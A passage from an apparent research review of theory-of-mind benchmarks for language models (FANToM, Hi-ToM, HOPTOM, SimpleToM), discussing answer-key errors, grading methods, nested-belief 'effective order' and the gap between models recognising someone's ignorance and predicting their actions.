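GPT-4 therefore scored far below the students, with or without the yes/no questions. The fine-tuned model may have been much closer to them than its score of 53.7% indicates, since 75.0% is within the students' confidence interval.

Another difference was that one student answered a whole set and could remember the earlier answers, while the models received each question separately, along with the conversation. A student who has just decided that Kailey missed the news about the dog will probably leave her off both lists, and one who has misread the scene will probably repeat the mistake. This could help explain why the students' eight errors fell in only four sets.

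Those four sets may also have had faulty answer keys. Because only one student answered each set, nobody can tell whether the student or the key was wrong.

### Errors in the answer key

FANToM's answer key assumes that people know what was said while they were present and not what was said while they were away. *Perceptions to Beliefs* (2024) labels who perceived what in FANToM's short conversations and states the rule explicitly: a character perceives everything said between joining and leaving. One of its authors left out some conversations that did not fit the labelling format and applied the rule by hand to each of the rest.

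This rule can go wrong when a conversation is confused. In one conversation, Collin explains his family's New Year's Eve tradition while Elena is there. Elena leaves, and later Nina comes in and says she is back. Collin greets her as Elena. The question is whether Collin thinks Nina knows about the tradition. According to the answer key, he thinks she doesn't, because Nina was not there when he explained it. A model answered that he thinks she does, because he seems to have mistaken her for Elena.

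The model's answer is at least as good as the official one. The question is about Collin's beliefs, and if he thinks he is talking to Elena, he has good reason to think she heard him. The mix-up probably began with InstructGPT, which wrote the dialogue. Its instructions described each arriving character as one who "comes back after leaving", and Elena had left.

Under all-correct scoring, this one answer fails the whole set. The model could correctly say that Nina herself does not know about the tradition, leave her off both lists, answer every yes/no question correctly, and still get a result that looks exactly like illusory theory of mind.

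Even a small share of wrong labels can lower the pass rate substantially when each set has many questions. If 1% of labels are wrong, independently of each other, and each set has thirteen questions (close to FANToM's average), a model that answers every question correctly would pass about 88% of the sets (0.99¹³). With 3% wrong labels, it would pass about 67%.

However, FANToM's labels are not independent, because the two lists and all the yes/no answers depend on the same judgement about who heard the information. If that judgement is wrong, they are all wrong. When errors arise this way, a 1% error rate spoils about 1% of sets instead of 12%, and a perfect model would score close to 99%. But the label for the Nina question can be wrong while the lists are right, so a perfect model's actual score depends on how many of the errors are of each kind.

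The crowdworkers who rejected roughly 8.6% of sets checked the two-choice belief answers, and Kim and colleagues do not report a similar check of the list or yes/no answers. It is also unclear how many faulty sets the workers missed. Assuming they never rejected a good set, about 2.4% of the remaining sets would be faulty if they caught four in every five faulty ones, and about 9.4% if they caught only half.

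Errors on this scale would have made little difference to GPT-4's score in 2023, when it failed almost 90% of sets. They matter more for a model that passes two-thirds of sets. If 5% of sets had a faulty key, those sets could account for about 15% of such a model's failures.

Other benchmarks, such as BigToM, have similar problems. Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025) found incoherent stories and wrong answers in BigToM, so they had 510 people re-answer 600 sampled questions and kept only the 249 on which more than 90% of people agreed. This standard is strict, so many of the 351 dropped questions may have had a correct answer key but an unclear story. *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) excluded 50 BigToM questions because their stories left out the event on which the answer depended.

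They also had people answer 249 questions from a pool of nine benchmarks that includes FANToM. No answer won a majority on 30 of the questions, and the majority answer matched the key on the other 219. This suggests that unclear questions may be a bigger problem than plainly wrong keys. But one model had already answered all 249 correctly, which would tend to exclude questions with a wrong key.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for errors in benchmarks more generally, with a statistical method that estimates each question's difficulty from the pattern of models' answers. Of the questions the method flagged, 81% had a wrong or subjective label, compared with 3% of the others. Land and Bikel traced the errors to mechanical labelling rules, mistakes copied from earlier datasets, and ambiguous questions with no single defensible answer. The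 Nina question combines a mechanical rule with an ambiguous scene.

Correcting a benchmark does not necessarily eliminate models' failures. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) describes older benchmarks revised to remove wrong labels and ambiguous questions, so that a perfect score was possible. Models still made mistakes that label errors could not explain. Revising FANToM in the same way would show how much of the remaining gap comes from the models.

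### Who marks the answers

FANToM's original software marks yes/no answers by looking for particular words. It treats "knows" and "true" as "yes", for example, and "doesn't know" and "false" as "no". This works for a model that answers directly, but less well for one that replies, "David was there, but he never mentions the breed himself."

The free-response belief answers are harder to score. The software checks whether each answer is closer to the right option or the wrong one, but Kim and colleagues warn that nonsense, such as a character's name repeated over and over, can be closer to the right one. They therefore also measure how many words the answer shares with the right option, and say that a good model should score high on both measures.

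Their results show why this second check is necessary. With chain of thought, Falcon Instruct 40B scored 72.1% on the free-response question, higher than GPT-4's 66.7%. But its word-overlap score was 18.4, compared with GPT-4's 44.0, and it scored 51.7% on the two-choice version of the same question, which is about chance. Falcon probably didn't understand the characters' beliefs better than GPT-4 did.

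The software may also reject good answers. In the repository's results for the original task, Claude 3 Opus scored 79.2% on the two-choice belief question and 24.0% on the free-response version. The model may really have done worse without options to choose from, but the scoring may also have lowered its result. For example, the answer "Kailey was getting coffee when Linda said she had a golden retriever, so she wouldn't know" is correct but shares "Linda" and "golden retriever" with the wrong option. It may therefore get a lower mark than an answer that just says Kailey doesn't know.

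The question about Gina and the workouts has another problem. Its correct option, the music, is a mistaken guess, and someone might sensibly answer instead that Gina doesn't know, since she was away when Anna explained. Given the two options, the music is clearly the better choice. In a free response, "Gina doesn't know" matches neither option, but the software still has to match it to the closer one.

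These problems affect GPT-4's 8.2% on All* but not its 12.3% on All, which leaves out the free-response question.

A language model can mark answers instead. The 2026 rerun used gpt-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, to grade a sample of 174 question sets. Such a grader can mark the sentence about Kailey getting coffee as correct, and it can interpret a yes/no answer that never uses the expected words. It can also make mistakes, and if the answer key is wrong, as it may be for Nina and Elena, a grader that follows the key will mark a sensible answer wrong. The rerun changed the models, the sample and the grader, so the new grader may account for some of the rise in scores since 2023. Running both graders on the same answers would show how much of the rise comes from the marking.

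### Do the scores predict anything?

If a benchmark measures a useful ability, models that score well on it should also do well at tasks that need that ability. *Theory of mindのベンチマーク指標は対話能力と関係があるのか？* ("Are theory-of-mind benchmark scores related to dialogue ability?"; Iseno, Ohashi et al., 2026) tested this with seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model took FANToM, Hi-ToM and ToMBench, then did six dialogue tasks with a copy of itself or a simple simulated partner. In Taboo, for example, one player describes a word without using certain other words, for the partner to guess. In MutualFriends, two players with different lists of friends must find the one they share.

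The researchers then calculated correlations between benchmark scores and average scores on the dialogue tasks. A correlation of 1 would mean the scores rose together in a straight line, and 0 would mean they had no linear relationship.

| Benchmark or question type | Correlation with average dialogue score |
|---|---|
| FANToM overall | 0.85 |
| FANToM: belief | 0.87 |
| FANToM: who knows? | 0.72 |
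| FANToM: who can answer? | 0.59 |
| ToMBench overall | 0.66 |
| Hi-ToM overall | 0.45 |
| Hi-ToM: where the object really is | 0.84 |
| Hi-ToM: first-order belief | 0.80 |
| Hi-ToM: second-order belief | −0.08 |

Of the three benchmarks, FANToM correlated most strongly with performance on every dialogue task. Iseno and colleagues conclude that conversation-based tests and questions that ask directly about beliefs are more closely related to dialogue ability than stories and lists are.

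The researchers warn that these differences are very uncertain because they tested only seven models. In a sample that small, a correlation has to exceed 0.75 to be statistically significant. The standard 95% confidence interval is about 0.27 to 0.98 for FANToM's correlation of 0.85, and about −0.46 to 0.90 for Hi-ToM's 0.45. The data therefore can't establish that FANToM is the better predictor.

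The correlations may also not be due to theory of mind. Hi-ToM's question about where an object really is requires no reasoning about anyone's beliefs, but it predicted dialogue scores about as well as FANToM did. FANToM also had a correlation of 0.89 with Wordle, a game of guessing a hidden word from clues about its letters. The simplest explanation is that more capable models tend to do better at the benchmarks and the games.

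Iseno and colleagues used accuracy on each question type, not the All score. Their results don't show whether a model that answers whole sets correctly is a better conversation partner than one with the same single-question accuracy but scattered errors. To test that, researchers would need models with similar single-question scores but different All scores.

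## Can a model get a nested belief right without the simpler beliefs beneath it?

Language models sometimes answer a deeply nested question about a story correctly and get a simpler one about the same story wrong. This may not be chance, because the deeper answer often doesn't depend on the simpler one. The reverse problem is more common in older benchmarks, where a model can often answer a question that names four characters without tracking four separate beliefs.

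### The assumption behind Hi-ToM

A computer program generated the stories for Hi-ToM, the 2023 benchmark by He and colleagues. Five characters enter a room, and each may move an object to another container before leaving. Each story has one to three of these rounds. In half of the stories, characters also make false claims about the object afterwards, either to everyone or privately to one person. Under the rules in the prompt, a listener believes such a claim if the speaker left the room later than the listener did.

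The five questions about each story run from order zero to order four. Each higher order adds a name at the front, so "where Dan thinks it is" becomes "where Carol thinks Dan thinks it is". Joint accuracy counts an answer as correct only if all the lower-order answers are correct too. Scores on this measure fell from near perfect at order zero to near zero at order four. GPT-4, the best of the four models tested, got about 59% of single questions right.

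Joint accuracy can never rise from one order to the next, but ordinary accuracy also fell. The stricter joint score is based on He and colleagues' premise that a model can handle higher orders only if it can handle the lower ones.

FANToM's results give a reason to doubt this, since nesting a second belief did not make its questions harder. In Kim and colleagues' October results, GPT-4 did much better on second-order beliefs (63.0%) than on first-order ones (49.1%), though ChatGPT and InstructGPT with chain of thought did better on first-order ones. The second belief probably added little difficulty because everyone who stayed in the conversation saw Kailey leave. If Kailey doesn't know the dog's breed, Linda, who stayed, will also think Kailey doesn't know it.

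GPT-4 often seemed to skip layers of belief on Hi-ToM. It gave the same answer to the second-order question as to the first-order one in 72.4% of cases, although the two correct answers matched in only 30.9%. Its fourth-order and first-order answers matched in 59.8% of cases, compared with 22.2% in the answer key. He and colleagues also read 300 step-by-step answers from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and found the same habit. Asked where Jack thinks Hannah thinks William thinks the carrot is, one model chose the green box because Jack had last seen it there.

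Misreading the question is an unlikely cause, at least for newer models. *Mind Your Theory* asked models only how many nested beliefs a question contains. GPT-4o counted correctly for 92 of 100 Hi-ToM questions, and for all 100 with chain of thought. It did equally well without seeing the story, since the task requires little more than counting how often "thinks" appears.

### Counting events instead of names

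*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes counting the events that a question depends on. Its example is "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" Suppose all four watch the cake's last move, into a box, and each knows that the others are watching. Amy thinks it is in the box, Amy thinks Ben thinks it is in the box, and so on. The question has four layers, but the same event determines the answer at every layer, so anyone who knows where the cake is will answer correctly.

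They call the number of events needed the effective order. Keeping only the first *j* names in the chain gives a belief about the cake, and *s*ⱼ is the latest event in the story that settles that belief. The effective order of a question with *k* names is the number of different events among *s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₖ. It is 1 when everybody watches the last move together, and it is at most *k*.

In this invented version of the story, the same question has an effective order of four:

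| Event | Who sees it | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Dan puts the cake in the fridge and leaves | Amy, Ben, Carol, Dan | Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks it is in the fridge |
| Carol moves it to the oven and leaves | Amy, Ben, Carol | Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks it is in the oven |
| Ben moves it to the cupboard and leaves | Amy, Ben | Amy thinks Ben thinks it is in the cupboard |
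| Amy moves it to the box | Amy | Amy thinks it is in the box |

A model can reach "fridge" by finding the last event that all four people knew they shared, without first working out "cupboard" or "oven". The method in You et al. therefore searches the whole story again for each chain. A model that can't track who saw what for two people is still unlikely to do it reliably for four, but a wrong answer about Ben doesn't prove that a right answer about Dan was luck.

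A high effective order doesn't rule out every shortcut. Dan's own belief in this story is also "fridge", so a model that ignored the first three names would still answer correctly. You et al. check for such coincidences separately, calling a question shortcut-solvable if its answer matches the answer for a shorter chain, the first or last character's own belief, or the object's real location. Suppose Dan secretly looks through the window at the end and sees the cake in the box. His own belief is now "box", but the answer to the full question is still "fridge", and the question passes the check. Even then, a model could answer "fridge" by considering only where Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is, a shortcut their list doesn't cover.

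### What the older benchmarks required

When You and colleagues calculated the effective order of Hi-ToM's questions, only three of the 120 fourth-order ones needed four events.

| Hi-ToM question | Mean effective order | A different event for every layer | Answer matches a shorter chain or the real location | Questions with conflicting keys (of 120) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First order | 1.00 | 100% | 50.0% | 0 |
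| Second order | 1.40 | 40.0% | 66.7% | 35 |
| Third order | 1.68 | 9.2% | 79.2% | 48 |
| Fourth order | 2.07 | 2.5% | 85.0% | 55 |

One or two events were enough to answer 89 of the fourth-order questions. When a layer added no new event, the extra character had seen the same thing as the others in about half of the cases. In another third of the cases, characters had seen different parts of the story, but nobody had moved the object in between. In the rest, a single claim determined several layers. Two other benchmarks had the same weakness. Every layer needed its own event in only 36.2% of the second-order questions in ToMi and 6.6% of those in ExploreToM, a 2025 benchmark of program-generated stories.

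The last column of the table shows a different fault. Hi-ToM's released data contain every question twice, once with a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning and once without. The story and question are the same, so the answer should be too, but the answer key gives the two copies different answers for 138 of the 600 questions, including 55 fourth-order questions. A model that gave the same answer to both copies could therefore score at most 77% on fourth-order questions.

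An error of this size can't explain a joint accuracy near zero, so the models of 2023 really did fail, mostly on questions that depended on no more than two events. The audit matters more for interpreting high scores, because a model could do well on Hi-ToM's fourth-order questions without being able to distinguish four layers of belief.

### HOPTOM

To build their benchmark, HOPTOM, You et al. decided who sees and knows what before writing any text. Their ten plots include lies, honest mistakes, secret observation and people who are in the room but not paying attention. Each plot has ten variants with different names and settings, and each variant appears as both a narrative and a dialogue, for a total of 200 texts.

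Every text has five "certified" questions, one at each order from first to fifth. In these, a different event settles each layer. Every text also has four control questions at orders two to five. In most of these, several layers depend on the same event. In the others, the events differ but the answer is the same as the answer to a simpler question. Models answer in their own words.

The table shows the percentage of certified questions that each of four models answered correctly in September 2026 without extended thinking (reasoning at length before answering).

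| | First order | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol (OpenAI) | 92.0 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 69.5 | 33.0 | 42.5 | 16.0 | 21.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 72.5 | 34.5 | 41.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0 | 49.0 | 32.5 | 14.5 | 14.0 |
| Average | 73.5 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 20.0 | 21.9 |

Only DeepSeek's scores fell with each added order. Claude and Gemini did better at the third order than at the second, and GPT-6 Sol and Claude did better at the fifth than at the fourth. Each text has one certified question per order, so a model that scored higher at the deeper order must have answered the deeper question correctly and the simpler one incorrectly for some texts. Claude did this in at least 19 of the 200 texts between the second and third orders and in at least 11 between the fourth and fifth, and joint accuracy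 would count none of those deeper answers.

Some of the correct answers to nested questions may have been lucky. In the certified questions, as in the cake story above, each extra layer goes further back in time, so the deepest one depends on one of the earliest events. You et al. suggest that a model could get fifth-order questions right just by naming an early location. They don't explain why accuracy rises between the second and third orders. People showed the same pattern, with 31.7% correct at the second order and 58.3% at the third, so the second-order questions may be hard for some reason other than nesting.

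Those figures come from 20 adults recruited through a Chinese online survey panel, who read three of the stories. They got 33.3% of the certified questions right overall, but only 6.7% at the fourth order and 11.7% at the fifth. Unlike the models, they could not reread a story while answering. They missed more than 40% of even the first-order questions, which suggests that many had forgotten the details or never taken them in. This makes their results a poor baseline for judging the models.

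The comparison between certified questions and controls is more useful, because the same people answered both about the same stories. They got 41.7% of the fourth-order controls right and 6.7% of the fourth-order certified questions. Both kinds name four characters, so the number of names can't account for the difference. GPT-6 Sol showed a smaller difference in the same direction, and the other three models did badly on both kinds.

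The answer format affected Claude's score even more than the order did. When You and colleagues offered seven options instead of asking for a free response, Claude's score on the narrative questions, including controls, rose from 34.0% to 92.4%. GPT-6 Sol's barely changed, from 55.4% to 58.3%, and DeepSeek's fell from 36.2% to 30.0%. The researchers point out that options provide cues and let a model eliminate wrong answers, but it is unclear why this would help Claude so much more than the others. Claude's low scores in the table are therefore not a reliable measure of what it can work out.

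Time to reason helped all four models. Extended thinking raised their average to 60.5% at the fourth order and 57.9% at the fifth, about three times the scores for direct answers. A prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning helped less, with averages of 39.3% and 34.8% on the narratives. So the steep fall in the table largely reflects models answering without reasoning first, although they still missed about four in ten of the deepest questions with extended thinking.

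### Where the wrong answers come from

You and colleagues looked for the source of the errors in two smaller models whose internal workings they could inspect, Google's Gemma 4 31B and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. Both answered without extended thinking. Among certified questions of second order or higher, Gemma correctly answered 64% of those that a shortcut could solve, and Qwen3 answered 56%. Each model got about 10% of the remaining questions right.

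Many wrong answers were correct answers to a shorter version of the question. In the cake story, a model making this mistake would answer "oven", which is where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks the cake is. Such answers made up 75% of Gemma's fourth-order errors and 50% of Qwen3's. At the second order, the most common mistake was giving the last-named character's own belief. GPT-4's repeated answers on Hi-ToM fit this pattern, because Hi-ToM's first-order question is about that same character.

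Some of these matches would occur by chance. HOPTOM's multiple-choice version lists five wrong answers to each question. If three of them were answers to shorter versions of the question, a model that chose among the five at random would pick one of those three 60% of the time. Gemma's 75% would then be higher than chance, but Qwen3's 50% would not.

The researchers therefore tested which parts of the story each answer depended on. A language model uses attention to draw on earlier text, so they blocked attention from the question and answer to one paragraph at a time and measured how much less probable the model's original answer became. They report this in nats, where a drop of one nat divides the probability by about 2.7.

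| Average drop in nats after hiding a paragraph | Gemma | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers: paragraph that settles the full question | 16.7 | 12.1 |
| Correct answers: paragraph that settles a shorter version | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Shorter-version errors: paragraph that settles the shorter version | 12.6 | 11.2 |
| Shorter-version errors: paragraph that settles the full question | 0.01 | 0.13 |

A drop of 12 nats makes an answer more than 100,000 times less probable. When the models were right, they relied almost entirely on the paragraph that determines the answer to the full question. When they instead answered a shorter version of the question, they relied on the paragraph that determines that answer, and the paragraph they needed had almost no influence.

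This rules out the possibility that the models weighed both paragraphs and narrowly chose the wrong one. It is weaker evidence about why they chose it, because if a story mentions the oven in only one paragraph, hiding that paragraph will make "oven" less probable however the model arrived at that answer.

In another experiment, You and colleagues took pairs of third-order questions that differed in one name. They copied the model's internal state at a single word from one question into the other, a method called activation patching, and checked whether the answer changed. If a model built up the chain name by name, changing the first name should also change what it stores at the later ones. They found only a weak sign of this. Information about each name mostly went straight to the final word of the prompt, where the model forms its answer. The experiment provides little evidence that the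 models use simpler beliefs to work out deeper ones, though it doesn't rule out a hidden step-by-step process.

### Adult-level scores on another test

Street, Siy and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, reached a much more favourable conclusion about older models. They wrote seven short stories about everyday situations such as workplace competition and marital infidelity. Each story has ten true-or-false statements about what characters think, feel or want, two at each order from second to sixth. GPT-4 judged 89% of the statements correctly, Google's Flan-PaLM 84%, and people 90%.

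Their orders differ from Hi-ToM's because they include the person answering as the first mind, as well as mental states that a statement lists side by side. You et al. counted again, including only the states nested inside each other, and used a language model to estimate the effective order.

| Published order | Nested mental states | Mean effective order | GPT-4 | Flan-PaLM | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
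| Second | 1 | 1.00 | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Third | 2 | 1.07 | 95% | 95% | 93% |
| Fourth | 3 | 1.50 | 73% | 79% | 82% |
| Fifth | 3–4 | 1.50 | 82% | 77% | 98% |
| Sixth | 3–4 | 2.00 | 93% | 71% | 82% |

No statement in the test had an effective order above three. For 10 of the 21 true statements with at least three nested states, the story directly states what one character thinks about another's thoughts, so a model can find the answer in a single sentence.

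More than 29,000 people each judged one statement, and Street and colleagues marked a statement as correct for humans if most people got it right. If 60% of people were right about every statement, the human score would be 100%. The models therefore matched a majority vote, which is usually more accurate than the average adult. But GPT-4's apparent lead at the sixth order, 93% to 82%, was not statistically significant, and each percentage is based on just 14 statements, tested in four slightly different ways.

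GPT-4 did significantly better at the sixth order than at the fourth. Street and colleagues suggest that people may switch to a different mental process for very deep nesting, and that GPT-4 may have learned the pattern from human writing. With so few statements, a few unusually hard ones at the fourth order could also have produced the difference. Effective order is higher for the sixth-order statements, so it doesn't explain the rise.

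Street, Siy and colleagues (2024) concluded in a preprint of the same study that the best models had "developed a generalised capacity" for theory of mind. In the published version, they are more cautious and warn that success on these statements may not carry over to dialogue or to interaction between several agents.

True-or-false questions are especially vulnerable to shortcuts, as psychologists found with the older test this one is based on. Wilson, Hruby and colleagues (2023), in *Is Recursive "Mindreading" Really an Exception to Limitations on Recursive Thinking?*, took a statement with nine nested mental states from that test and shortened it from either end in all 16 possible ways. Fourteen of the shortened statements had the same answer as the original, "false". Someone who followed only two or three of the nine mental states would probably be marked correct.

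They then wrote new stories in which most shortened versions of the question led to different answers. On questions with five levels, people scored 80% on the old stories and 17% on the new ones, where guessing among the seven options would give about 14%. The story stayed on the screen throughout, so forgetting can't explain the drop, though it might explain the HOPTOM results. But the new stories also have more changes of perspective to follow, which may have lowered scores too.

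In a second study, Wilson and colleagues offered some people a £10 bonus, encouraged them to take their time, and asked them a question at each lower level before the fifth. These people got 45% of the fifth-level questions right, compared with 15% for those without this help. Each question had its own answer, which people could work out without the previous ones. The simpler questions may have helped by showing people a method, although the experiment can't separate their effect from that of the money.

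Other evidence suggests that people can go deeper. In *Does reading words help you to read minds?* (Jones, Trott and Bergen, 2024), students chose the right continuation of a story 85% of the time and stayed above chance through seven levels of nested belief. GPT-3 roughly matched the students through the fourth level but did no better than chance from the fifth on. Students still scored 81% when they judged one continuation at a time, so their success did not depend mainly on comparing the options. But the stories came from an earlier study, and Wilson and colleagues had found that more than half of that study's questions either allowed shortened reasoning or had similar flaws.

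## Why can a model say what someone believes and then mispredict what they do?

In the marble test, researchers infer what a child thinks Sally believes from where the child predicts she will look. But language models often say correctly that a person is unaware of something, then predict that the person will act as if they knew it. Reminding a model of the person's ignorance often corrects the prediction, especially in larger models, so part of the trouble is that models don't take that ignorance into account unprompted. It is harder to say whether they lack an ability or fail to use one they have.

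### Mary and the mouldy chips

One story by Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, is about a can of Pringles with mouldy chips in it. Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model then gets three questions, each with two possible answers:

- Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? (No.)
- Will she pay for the chips or report the mould? (Pay.)
- Mary paid for the chips. Was that reasonable? (Yes.)

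All three answers depend on Mary not knowing about the mould. The story never mentions what she sees or thinks, so a model has to infer that nobody can see into a closed can. The benchmark has 1,147 such stories in ten kinds of setting, including second-hand sales, locked phones and bags with surprising contents. Language models wrote 3,600 candidates, and Gu and colleagues kept those that none of three crowdworkers objected to. The workers checked that the person was unlikely to notice the hidden fact, and that one action made sense only if the person knew it and the other only if they didn't.

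Gu and colleagues released the benchmark in October 2024 and later added newer models. The table gives percentages for some of them. The last column shows the upper limit on the all-correct score, which is the smallest of the three percentages.

| Model (version) | Is the person aware? | What will they do? | Was it reasonable? | Highest possible all-correct score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (November 2023) | 36.5 | 7.6 | 29.1 | 7.6 |
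| Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) | 98.3 | 64.4 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 | 24.9 |
| o1-preview (September 2024) | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 | 59.5 |
| o1 (December 2024) | 98.6 | 58.8 | 32.5 | 32.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 | 40.0 |

Every model here except GPT-3.5 was nearly always right about awareness, but all of them did worse at predicting the action. People who answered the same questions about 50 of the stories were much more consistent. o1-preview, the earliest of the three OpenAI reasoning models, beat both o1 and GPT-5 on the last two questions.

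Someone might also answer the judgement question by the outcome, and call it unreasonable to buy the chips because they were mouldy. Gu and colleagues tried several wordings, such as whether it was "wrong" of Mary to pay, and three strong models scored 30% or lower on all of them. None of the wordings specified that Mary should be judged by what she knew, so some of the low scores may come from judging her by the outcome.

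The awareness scores have a weakness too, because every story is about someone who doesn't know the hidden fact, so the right answer to the first question is always "no". A model that always said "no" would score 100%. Gu and colleagues left out stories in which the person knows, because a model could answer those correctly from the facts alone. But pairing the two kinds of story, as in the milk stories, would have shown whether a model was working out what Mary could know.

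### Scores below chance

Saxena, Janzen and Maaß reported an even wider gap in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (October 2026). Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, scored 99.4% on awareness, 28.9% on behaviour and 26.2% on judgement.

Random guessing would give about 50% on each question. Llama scored 28.9% on 1,147 stories (95% confidence interval 26.3% to 31.6%), which is far too low to be chance. It tended to choose the wrong option, which in these stories is always what the person would do if they knew the hidden fact. This is the omniscient observer's error again, except that here Llama had just said that the person didn't know the fact.

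Llama's three scores average 51.5%, but it can't have answered all three questions correctly for more than 26.2% of the stories, which is its score on the judgement question. It would reach that limit only if it also got the other two questions right for all of those stories. If its errors were independent, it would get all three right for about 7.5% of the stories (0.994 × 0.289 × 0.262). The lowest possible figure is zero, because the stories with a correct prediction and those with a correct judgement need not overlap.

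These figures depend heavily on how researchers obtain a model's answer. Gu and colleagues asked for a letter, (A) or (B). Saxena and colleagues calculated the probability the model assigned to the full wording of each option and took the more probable one, a method that tends to favour shorter wording. The studies had two models in common and got very different results for them.

| | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
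|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Gu and colleagues | 88.1 | 38.5 | 54.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Saxena and colleagues | 99.4 | 28.9 | 26.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Gu and colleagues | 76.4 | 25.3 | 23.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Saxena and colleagues | 83.4 | 50.7 | 74.0 |

Qwen's judgement score differs by about 50 points on the same stories. Both studies found a gap between awareness and behaviour in both models, but the size of the gap varies even for the same model, and the judgement scores vary more.

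Gu and colleagues also found that Llama got the behaviour wrong and the judgement right in 33% of stories, and did the reverse in 17%. Given its overall scores of 38.5% on behaviour and 54.6% on judgement, it must have got both right in about 21.5% of stories. That is close to the 21.0% expected if the two answers were unrelated (0.385 × 0.546), so Llama was apparently not using one view of what Mary knew to answer both questions.

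### Missing ability or unused ability?

Saxena and colleagues consider two hypotheses. Models may lack some of the reasoning needed to get from a mental state to an action, or they may have the relevant knowledge but not reliably apply it when they answer normally. To compare these hypotheses, the researchers gave models different kinds of help and measured how much of the gap each kind closed.

The simplest kind of help is a reminder. After the model answers the awareness question, the researchers put that question and the model's answer before the next question. The second kind is an example, a behaviour question about a different story from the same kind of setting, with its correct answer. The third, test-time training, uses that same example to adjust a small set of added weights in three steps. The researchers reset the weights before the next question, so the adjustments don't accumulate.

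| Llama 3.1 8B | Behaviour | Judgement | Average of all three questions | Highest possible all-correct score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 28.9 | 26.2 | 51.5 | 26.2 |
| Test-time training | 37.1 | 26.4 | 54.2 | 26.4 |
| Reminder | 63.2 | 34.0 | 65.5 | 34.0 |
| Reminder and test-time training | 69.7 | 33.7 | 67.7 | 33.7 |
| Answered example | 66.0 | 14.0 | 59.8 | 14.0 |

Llama gained 40.8 points on behaviour with both kinds of help and 34.3 with the reminder alone. The answered example raised behaviour almost as much but cut the judgement score nearly in half. Llama's average therefore rose by eight points, even though the highest all-correct score it could have achieved fell from 26.2% to 14.0%.

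An answered example raised behaviour scores for the other two models. It lowered Qwen's judgement score from 74.0% to 45.4% but raised that of GPT-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, from 3.1% to 26.8%. With an example from an unrelated setting, GPT-oss reached 42.2%, which is still below chance.

Larger models gained more from reminders. In Gu and colleagues' tests, a reminder raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's behaviour score from 67.0% to 96.9% and its judgement score from 24.9% to 84.1%. GPT-4o's behaviour score rose from 49.5% to 82.8%, but its judgement score rose only from 15.3% to 42.2%.

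GPT-4o's written reasoning shows one way the error arises. In one story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox to the community garden. When prompted to think step by step, GPT-4o listed the snake among the facts, reasoned that the neighbour would put safety first, and predicted that the neighbour would call animal control. Its reasoning didn't address whether the neighbour knew about the snake. When prompted to consider what each person was aware of, it noted that the neighbour couldn't know about the snake and predicted that the neighbour would offer to help carry the toolbox.

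### Why the recovery doesn't settle it

As Saxena and colleagues say, these results fit the hypothesis of unused ability but leave the other hypothesis open. A reminder gives the model the answer and also shows that Mary's awareness matters. Noticing unprompted that it matters is arguably part of the ability under test. If so, a model that needs the reminder lacks part of that ability, even though it can finish the reasoning once someone has started it.

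Chung and colleagues separated the two parts of the reminder. They tested Jev on 200 SimpleToM behaviour questions. Jev is a model that chooses among listed options and gives each a probability instead of writing text.

| What the prompt added | Jev's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.0% |
| The awareness question, without an answer | 80.5% |
| The question and Jev's own answer | 88.5% |
| The question and the opposite answer | 75.5% |

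About two-thirds of the gain came from just asking the question. Even when given the opposite of its own answer, Jev was more accurate than with no help. When Chung and colleagues replaced Jev's answers with a fixed "no", none of its predictions changed. Jev could therefore have gained the extra eight points without inferring anything about the particular person in the story.

An answered example has a similar problem, because the correct action in SimpleToM is always that of someone who suspects nothing. A model may learn from one example to pick the uneventful option, and Saxena and colleagues acknowledge that their examples from unrelated settings don't rule this out. The answers clearly mattered in the training, because the same number of training steps on the story text alone left Llama's average almost unchanged, at 51.7%. But the answers could have either taught Llama a habit of answering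 or brought out an existing ability to use what it knew.

A model that fails even with help doesn't necessarily lack the ability either. Test-time training on answered questions left Qwen's score on Hi-ToM, the benchmark of nested beliefs, unchanged at 40.7%. Putting the same questions and answers in the prompt instead raised it to 60.6%.

### Mixed results on OpenToM and DynToM

Saxena and colleagues looked for the same gap in two benchmarks with longer stories and found a much less regular pattern. In one OpenToM story, Amir likes scarves, and he watches Diego move a scarf from a basket to a donation bin. One question is how Amir feels about this, which the researchers count as recognising a mental state. Another is how full the basket is from Amir's point of view, which they count as applying one. DynToM, the other benchmark, follows characters through five scenes. Its recognition questions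 are about what someone believes, feels or intends in one scene, and its application questions are about how such states are related or change.

| | Recognition | Application | Gap | Application, with answered examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenToM: Qwen | 46.5 | 38.0 | 8.5 | 66.5 |
| OpenToM: Llama | 46.1 | 40.9 | 5.2 | 61.5 |
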